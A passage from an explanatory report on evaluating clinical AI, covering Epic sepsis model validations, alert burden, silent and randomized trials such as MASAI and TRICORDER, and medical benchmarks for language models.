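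These results support Epic. The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold, and its AUROCs were at or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, except at Michigan, where the AUROC was just below that range. It also performed much better than the first before doctors suspected sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

Leaving out some cases made the model look better, though. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total.

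The number of alerts is still high. In the 12-hour column, each score above the threshold counts as an alert, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can account for many alerts. Over a whole stay, staff would have to assess four to eight alerts for each correct one. That may be acceptable if an alert only adds a patient to a watch list, but much less so if it interrupts a nurse.

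The mix of patients probably explains some of the difference between sites. At MetroHealth, the median visit without sepsis lasted about five hours, which suggests many were short emergency visits by people who were never very ill. A model can easily rank such patients below someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 there overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from that department. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model mainly on its wards.

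Dutta and colleagues report that performance did not fall significantly when they tested only predictions made before treatment. For Sepsis-3, this held for predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate test. The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the first did, but it still works better once doctors have started looking for sepsis.

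### Judging each patient or each prediction

Most of these AUROCs use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes a model that keeps updating its predictions look better than it is. They tested the second version, as Epic supplies it before any local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston.

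With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. The team then evaluated the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each one. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

The gap arises partly because the one-score method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, the team used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignored earlier alerts, even though nurses would have had to respond to them. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Most of these patients also went home within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

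The hour-by-hour method starts two hours after admission, but most sepsis at Tufts began within the first 12 hours, so the method misses part of the period when most cases began. It also differs from the methods that Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues used to judge individual predictions, which gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for windows of 4 to 12 hours. The low figure from Tufts therefore can't be attributed simply to the lack of local retraining.

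Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the average AUROC dropped to 0.53. A patient who develops sepsis has often triggered a false alert earlier, and muting can then suppress the later, correct one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

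A German study also found that measured performance depended on the evaluation method, and that it dropped sharply between countries. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a model trained on MIMIC, the public dataset from Boston, on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin. When the researchers used only one prediction per patient, six hours before onset, the Berlin figure fell to 0.61.

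The Berlin records had no culture results, so the researchers had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Some of the drop may therefore come from the changed definition rather than the model. The drop was still unusually large. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues reviewed tests of intensive care models on outside data in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* and found an average fall in AUROC of 0.037, although about half of the studies reported more than 0.05.

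### A university model at another health system

Duke University's Sepsis Watch still performed well when researchers tested it elsewhere. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how a team from several disciplines began designing the system for Duke's emergency department in 2016. The design included what staff would do with the system's output. In a six-month pilot, it identified an average of seven high-risk patients a day, few enough for a small team to review.

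In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. These results don't clearly make Sepsis Watch a better choice for a hospital than Epic's model, because the test covered only emergency departments, where sepsis models tend to do best. The second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in a separate emergency department study.

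The two models differ less in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across thresholds. It was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch at Summa and 0.24 for Epic's model at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3. This measure depends on how common sepsis is, so it can't establish which model is better either, but the values suggest that false alarms would be frequent with both.

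The Summa test used stored records from 2020 and 2021, and members of the Duke team took part. It is good evidence that a model from one university can still rank patients well in a different kind of hospital. Comparing the Duke model fairly with Epic's would require running both on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same timing rules. Even then, better accuracy wouldn't prove that a system saves lives, though studies of some sepsis systems in live care have reported that they do.

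### How a hospital can test a model itself

A hospital considering a sepsis model can do most of the testing with its own records and the model's stored scores. The studies above suggest this procedure:

1. **Decide who will respond to an alert and how.** A nurse who checks the patient can tolerate more false alarms than a doctor who is expected to start antibiotics. This decision also determines which patients belong in the test.
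2. **Choose a definition of sepsis and a starting time before looking at any results.** Clinicians should check a sample of records to see whether the computer's labels are right. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35.
3. **Run the model silently and save every score with its time.** If staff see the alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics, which changes who meets the definition. The model should stay the same throughout.
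4. **Count the patients the model can't help.** These include people who develop sepsis before the first usable score. They belong in the total of missed cases, even if the developer recommends excluding them.
5. **Set a time window that matches the response.** If staff need an hour to assess a patient and start treatment, an alert ten minutes before onset is too late, while one three days earlier is probably a coincidence. The hospital should then repeat the count using only alerts raised before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.
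6. **Compare several thresholds.** For each, the hospital needs the sensitivity, the typical warning time, the number of alerts a day and the number of alerts per true case. It should include repeated alerts and simulate any muting it plans to use.
7. **Break the results down by department and patient group.** At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.
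8. **Check the chosen threshold on later patients.** A threshold that looks best on one set of records may owe part of its score to chance.

The daily workload is often easier to judge than a percentage. With a threshold of 9, the model at Mass General Brigham caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all visits. Over the 168 days of the study, it flagged about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, and about 29 of those patients had sepsis. If each check took five minutes, staff would spend about 21 hours a day checking flagged patients. A higher threshold would reduce the work but miss more patients with sepsis, and no more than half of the flags were correct at any threshold.

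Too many alerts can lead a hospital to stop using a model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, after nurses complained about the number of alerts. A hospital should therefore set a limit on the daily workload during testing, and ask the nurses who will do the checks what that limit should be.

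Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed many patients that a threshold of 14 would have caught.

### Local retraining or one general model

Retraining lets a model learn from a hospital's own patients, laboratory methods and habits of recording data. The strong results for Epic's second version seem to support retraining, but they may also reflect changes from the first version in the type of algorithm and the definition of sepsis. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues retrained the model, so the study can't show how well it would have done without retraining. With one score per patient, the general version at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the retrained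 versions.

Retraining also takes data and staff time. Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to its own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters. If sepsis was as common in those encounters as it was later, they would have included about 7,000 cases. A small hospital with 10,000 visits a year might have 300 cases a year, too few to retrain a complicated model reliably. It could instead keep the general version and choose its own threshold, which needs much less data.

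A retrained model can also learn a hospital's poor practices. If doctors on one ward order cultures late, the records will show sepsis beginning later than it did, and the model may learn to predict it late. Retraining leaves each hospital with a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about the others. A general model is easier to study because every test at a new hospital adds evidence about the same software.

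The most useful comparison for a large hospital would be to run the general and retrained versions silently on the same patients for a few months. If the retrained version catches more cases early enough to treat them, with the same number of alerts, the hospital has a good reason to maintain its own model. If the difference is small, the general version with a local threshold is probably the better choice, since the hospital wouldn't have to repeat the training whenever its patients or equipment change.

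## Testing a model in live care

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone does something useful that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Tests on stored records can't show whether this happens.

### Why an accurate model may change nothing

Staff may ignore a model's alerts. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue as to the model. Staff may also already know about the problem a model flags, as doctors often did with alerts from the first version of the Epic model.

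Even a correct, timely warning may not lead to better treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a model's alerts, compared with about 60% without them. The alerts therefore led to about one more patient in twelve being treated within the hour. Deaths will fall noticeably only if faster treatment greatly improves those patients' chances of survival.

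Staff may also rely on a model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can sway experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

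The absence of a warning can mislead people too. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Doctors who get used to AI may also do worse without it. At four Polish centers, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced AI. In the three months afterward, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since differences in the patients or the season may explain the drop. In a randomized trial, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors used it, so a hospital could benefit from the software and still become dependent on it.

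### From silent running to a controlled comparison

A hospital can look for these problems in stages, with limited risk to patients at each one:

| Stage | Question | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Does the model work on this hospital's live data? | Sensitivity, calibration, alerts per day, missing inputs, delays | The model fails a minimum standard chosen in advance, overall or for one group of patients |
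| Small supervised use | Do staff understand the output and respond sensibly? | Response times, rejected advice, wrong advice that staff followed, extra work | The output contributes to a serious error, or staff still ignore most alerts after a redesign |
| Controlled comparison | Do patients do better than they would without the model? | Patient outcomes, harms and costs in both groups | An independent committee finds more harm than a limit chosen in advance |

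*The silent trial* shows why silent running is worthwhile. It followed a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in silent running, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the share with a blockage on each side and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

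The hospital also has to decide what to do if the hidden model flags a danger that the staff seem to have missed. Someone could review the flags after a delay, but if anyone acts on them, the test is no longer silent. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for this stage, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found huge variation in how researchers run such trials.

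Supervised use might begin on one ward for a few weeks, with a senior clinician checking every case in which the model influenced care. A pilot of this size is enough to find confusing wording or an alert that reaches the wrong person. It is far too small to show a change in deaths, so a hospital shouldn't treat good pilot results as proof of benefit.

### Ways to compare care with and without a model

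A randomized trial assigns care with or without the model at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. Randomizing individual patients is the most efficient method, but the same staff often treat both groups. A nurse who has seen many sepsis alerts may start looking harder for sepsis in the control group too, which makes the model's effect look smaller than it is.

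Randomizing clinicians or teams reduces this problem. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial that randomized 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. Some teams got a model that checks electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a weak heart. These teams diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% for the other teams. But patients may still see doctors from both groups, and more diagnoses don't necessarily lead to better outcomes.

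Randomizing whole hospitals or practices separates the groups best, but requires many more patients. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less new information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by:

1 + (patients per hospital − 1) × correlation between patients at the same hospital

With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is about 5. A trial of 10,000 patients then gives about as much information as one that randomized 2,000 patients individually.

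A stepped-wedge trial also randomizes hospitals, but all of them eventually get the model, in random order. Sánchez describes one at four stroke centers that tested software for detecting blocked brain arteries and alerting the team. The software cut the time until clot removal began by about 11 minutes. More hospitals have the model in the later months, so analysts have to separate its effect from other changes over time, which is difficult with only four hospitals.

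Before-and-after studies compare a hospital with its own past. They are cheap and need no control group, but anything else that changed at the same time may explain the result. A hospital may also buy a model after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Comparing trends over many months is more reliable than comparing two averages, and comparing against similar hospitals that didn't install the model helps even more.

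### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is one of the strongest tests of a clinical AI model so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Only 172 women declined to take part.

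The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks that showed suspicious areas. They made the final decision and recalled only 39% of the women the software placed in its highest-risk category. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

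| Result | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (plausible range 9% to 51%) and required 44% fewer readings. The software failed to process several hundred mammograms, which two radiologists then read as usual. Hernström and colleagues kept the affected women in the AI group, so the results reflect how the system worked in practice, including when it failed.

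Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18.

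The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly did. It didn't show that AI reduces them, since the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI (82, compared with 93 without it), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

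Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here counts only cancers found at screening or in the interval afterward. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, and finding those early could help. They may also include cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment.

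The types of extra cancer found with AI are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. The next screening round should provide better evidence. If AI mainly found dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should then have fewer cancers, especially advanced ones. None of the three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

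MASAI tested one company's software on one manufacturer's machines, in a program that recalls few women. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading for AI to replace. But for a screening program like Sweden's, the trial is good evidence that AI can replace most second readings without missing more cancers. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

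### An AI stethoscope that few doctors used

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), also in *The Lancet*, found no clear increase in heart failure diagnoses at primary care practices given the stethoscope. The device records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds, then checks them for signs of a weak heart, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. The trial randomized 205 British practices with about 1.5 million patients, and 96 of the practices received the stethoscopes and training. Over 12 months, their rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 0.94 times that of the other practices, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.02.

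Doctors used the device on fewer than 2% of patients, recording 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients. *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact* (2026), the publisher Elsevier's account of a meeting of health care leaders, reports that five practices made 35% of the recordings. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf), one of the researchers explains that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and didn't connect well to patient records.

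Patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as patients who weren't. But this comparison wasn't randomized, and doctors probably chose patients who were breathless or had swollen legs, who were already more likely to have heart failure. The stethoscope may still help despite the randomized result, because doubling detection among 2% of patients with average risk would have raised total diagnoses by only about 2%, too little for the trial to detect. The trial does show that supplying the stethoscopes and training wasn't enough to improve detection across these practices.

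### Sepsis systems and deaths

The best-known claims that clinical AI saves lives come from two sepsis systems, and neither claim comes from a randomized trial. In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported an 18.7% relative reduction in hospital deaths with the Johns Hopkins system. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The system was running for all of these patients, so the study did not measure the effect of installing it.

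A fast response may have saved some of these patients, but it may also be a sign of a well-staffed ward or a case that was easier to recognize and treat. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The study supports the claim that patients do better when staff respond quickly to an alert, but it can't show how many patients would have died without the system.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024), a study at UC San Diego, is closer to a test of installing a model. It compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before two emergency departments switched on a model called COMPOSER with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Nurses received fewer than two alerts each per month on average and said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases.

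Hospital deaths among these patients fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. Boussina and colleagues report a larger reduction of 1.9 points (17% in relative terms) because they compared the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same months without the alerts. A prediction above 10.3% is reasonable, since the alerts began in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But more than half of the reported reduction depends on that prediction, and the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 points.

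There are other reasons for caution. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the alerts and 7.9 after. If the alerts led staff to test and treat more mild infections, some of those patients would have been counted as sepsis cases, which could have lowered the death rate without saving any lives. But patients were about equally ill in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely. The hospital had also surveyed and trained its nurses, and the training may account for some of the improvement.

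Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%, which makes a real benefit more plausible. Boussina and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, and they call for randomized trials at several hospitals. Their study is a good reason to run one, and a hospital with similar patients could reasonably try the system in the meantime, though the evidence isn't strong enough to promise another hospital 17% fewer deaths.

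Boussina and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sepsis models: one of 142 patients, in which a different model reduced deaths, and one at a single center, in which patients had more days alive and out of the hospital when staff used Epic's sepsis score. Both were too small to settle whether such models help patients. Epic's first model did badly in many accuracy tests, but even a weak model may help if it prompts staff to check patients they would otherwise have overlooked.

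### How much evidence to demand

Some researchers want randomized trials that measure patient outcomes before hospitals rely on a model. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a model, like a treatment, by whether it improves outcomes, although it accepts that trials are expensive. The results above support this view. An analysis of only the patients examined with the AI stethoscope would have suggested that it nearly doubled diagnoses, but the randomized comparison found no increase.

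Some hospital leaders would rather deploy a model, monitor it and adjust. At the Elsevier meeting, Matea Deliu, a chief clinical information officer in London's health service, said she would "never deploy" if she waited for every start-up to produce rigorous academic evidence. Her hospital has problems to fix now. The meeting was invitation-only, so it doesn't show how many leaders agree with her, but rigorous evidence can take years. MASAI's main result came almost five years after the first woman joined the trial.

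Software also changes during a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. MASAI remains relevant because it mainly tested a way of working, with one reader for most women and two for those at highest risk. A screening program can check a new version on stored images and repeat the trial only if the software or the way radiologists use it changes substantially.

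Waiting for trials could keep a useful tool from patients for years, and small companies may run out of money before the trials finish. But a hospital that deploys a model without trials may spend money and staff time on something that doesn't help, or cause harm that nobody notices. According to the Elsevier account, the patients most likely to be harmed by a biased model are also the least likely to appear in the feedback that would reveal it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so hospitals can't assume that models will be adjusted after deployment.

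Monitoring can show that a model has become less accurate or that staff ignore it, but unlike a trial, it cannot show how many patients would have died without the model. Researchers in San Diego had detailed monitoring data and still had to estimate that number.

Hospitals can get much of what both sides want by randomizing the rollout. A health system that can't train every hospital at once could draw lots for the order and compare outcomes using its routine records. In TRICORDER, doctors decided when to use the device, and the results were measured from routine records. The findings were published a little over two years after the first practice was assigned.

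To test a model that sends alerts, a hospital could run it on every patient and randomly decide whose alerts staff see. It should then compare all the flagged patients in the two groups, so that the alerts can't change who counts as a case. An ethics committee would need to agree that usual care without the alerts is acceptable, which is harder to argue once the hospital has told staff that the model saves lives. It is therefore best to randomize before full installation.

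Such a trial needn't be slow if hospitals work together. It would need about 6,400 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8%. Two emergency departments would take more than two years to enroll that many at San Diego's rate, while ten similar pairs would take less than three months. Including flagged patients who turn out not to have sepsis would make the trial larger, but would also reveal any harm from unnecessary treatment.

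Not every model needs this much evidence. If software only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans that will all be read the same day, silent running and close monitoring are probably enough. The case for a randomized trial is much stronger when a model replaces a human check, as in MASAI, or leads staff to give or withhold treatment.

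## Testing language models for clinical use

The MASAI trial tested software that does one task, whereas the same general-purpose language model can explain a blood test to a patient, summarize a hospital record for a doctor and suggest a treatment. A model that does one of these well may do another badly, so researchers have to test each use separately.

A language model's answers are harder to grade than a sepsis score, which researchers can compare with what later happened to the patient. A language model may write three paragraphs with the right diagnosis, a wrong dose and no mention of an allergy, and someone has to judge how good that answer is. The model can also give different answers to the same question, so asking each question once may not be enough.

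Companies release new versions of language models every few months, often before researchers have finished studying the previous ones. The models also learn from so much text that it may include the test questions and their answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this form of leakage because they can't see the training data.

### The main kinds of test

Exam questions are the simplest to mark, but they are too easy for current models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models released in November, dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the models scored too close to the maximum.

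A harder test uses difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Researchers give a model everything except the final diagnosis, which it must work out.

For graded conversations, physicians write a rubric listing what a reply should and shouldn't contain, and another language model usually applies it. Suppose a rubric awards 5 points for sending a patient with chest pain to the emergency department and 3 for asking about blood thinners, and deducts 4 for an unsafe dose. A reply that sends the patient to the emergency department but doesn't ask about blood thinners and gives an unsafe dose earns 1 point out of 8, or 12.5%.

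In a simulated record system, the model has to look up results, order tests or drugs, and document what it did.

| Kind of test | Example | Task | Best score out of 100, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | NEJMQA-Exams | Answer medical exam questions | Close to the maximum |
| Case puzzles | InclusionMed-DxFiles | Diagnose 312 published cases | 58.7 (average with HealthBench Professional) |
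| Graded conversations | HealthBench Professional | Write the next reply in 525 conversations with clinicians | 58.7 (average with DxFiles) |
| Simulated records | PhysicianBench | Complete 100 clinical tasks in an artificial EHR | About 56 (average with 22 medical computing tasks) |
| Simulated administration | CHI-Bench | Handle 75 insurance and care management cases | 25.3 |

The best model depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on puzzles and conversations but completed only 16% of the administrative cases, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1.

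Scoring rules also affect how good a model looks. PhysicianBench checks an average of almost seven items per case, and a model fails the case if it gets any of them wrong. The ten top-ranked models failed about 14% of the checks but a much larger share of the cases. The strict rule is reasonable for a model that acts on its own, since a patient can be harmed if the model orders the right new drug but does not stop the old one.

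DxFiles is a private test, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on it. But the original cases were published in a famous journal, so a model may still have learned some of the answers. Cases published after the model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

### Comparisons with physicians

In the most widely quoted comparison, from 2025, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85.5% of a set of cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians with 5 to 20 years' experience solved about 20%. Stanford HAI notes that the physicians worked without their usual tools. Doctors facing a difficult case would normally look things up and ask a specialist. The cases were also unusually hard, so the result doesn't show that the system would do better than doctors in an ordinary clinic.

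Another study from the same period tested OpenAI's o1-preview under conditions closer to practice. On questions about managing patients, the model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use conventional resources, but the questions covered only five cases. The study also used records from 76 real emergency patients. The model's diagnoses were exactly or very nearly right in 67% to 83% of these cases, depending on how much information was available, and it did better than both attending physicians at every stage. These results are stronger evidence of diagnostic ability than success on a puzzle, although the comparison included only two doctors and the model did not influence anyone's care.

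### What an average score hides

Two models with almost the same score can carry very different risks. *WHBench* (2026) tested models on women's health and also counted safety failures, which are answers that included something unsafe or left out something needed for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a safety failure in 27.0% of its answers, compared with 47.5% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, still had a safety failure in 12.8% of its answers.

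Newer models show similar differences. On HealthBench Professional, the ten top-ranked models in *InclusionMed* did best at communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. Their median scores were 48.8 for safety and ethics and 47.0 for medical calculations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth overall but scored 21.0 for safety and ethics. All ten did worse at planning treatment than at assessing and diagnosing patients.

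Scores also depend on which language model grades the answers. In *MeditronFO* (2026), researchers graded an OpenAI model's answers to HealthBench, an earlier and broader set of conversations, with a different language model from the one OpenAI used. The score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on a third version. A hospital therefore can't compare HealthBench scores from two companies unless both used the same grader.

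### What the questions leave out

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks for models that advise the public. Only 110 (0.6%) contained text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary or a doctor's note. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% and imaging reports in 3.8%. A model could therefore do well on these benchmarks without having to interpret a long, repetitive record with contradictory notes.

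The benchmarks also had few questions about other common needs. Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Fewer than 0.7% of questions involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Of the 73 that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 were posts from an online forum, so the benchmarks barely tested how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis over several messages.

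Some of these comparisons are rough. Children and older adults accounted for about 11% of the questions, but the count relied on clues to age in the text, and many people don't mention their age. Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, also removed questions from health professionals, so their figures are of little use for judging tools for hospital staff. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that models do worse on the missing topics, and argue that these benchmarks can't be used to determine whether they do.

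Tests for professionals also have gaps. *InclusionMed* could identify a country for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. A hospital elsewhere would need to check whether a model recommends locally available drugs and follows local guidelines.

### The argument about unstated assumptions

Adding questions would fill some of these gaps, but Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) that no benchmark can fill all of them. Every benchmark rests on assumptions about how people will use the model, and these are usually unstated. Researchers can use real conversations to test assumptions about the task, such as whether users describe their symptoms completely. Testing assumptions about what happens afterward, such as whether users follow the advice, requires observing what people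 do.

Raman and colleagues applied this idea to a randomized study of chatbots as medical advisers, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). That study gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used sources of their own choice. By removing one assumption at a time, Raman and colleagues traced how the models' near-perfect performance disappeared:

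| Who answered, and from what information | Correct conditions |
|---|---|
| Model alone, from a complete description by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, from a single question by a member of the public | 83% |
| Model, in a back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
| Participants themselves, after using a model | 34% |

Better benchmarks could have revealed the first two drops, which total 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to how people used the answers. That figure is the remainder, so it includes the effect of anything else that differed between the tests. The first two drops would also have been different sizes if the researchers had removed the assumptions in another order.

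The argument is weaker for the study's second question, which kind of care to seek. The models alone chose correctly in only 56% of cases, and people using them did so in 44%. Most of the errors therefore already appeared when the models were tested without users. Someone looking for safe advice on whether to call an ambulance could have ruled out these models from that test alone.

On both questions, participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that users often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That may have been true of the three models tested, but they are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The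 study is still a good reason to test newer models with real users instead of assuming that a high score will carry over to real use.

### Advice for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

One might expect a trained user to benefit more from a language model than a member of the public would. Two studies in Africa tested this in working clinics.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its EHR. The tool uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician has entered and warn of possible mistakes. Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, and most of their patients have everyday problems such as infections. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one of them says the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

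The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), was encouraging. OpenAI, which worked on it with Penda, reports that reviews of patients' records from 39,849 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

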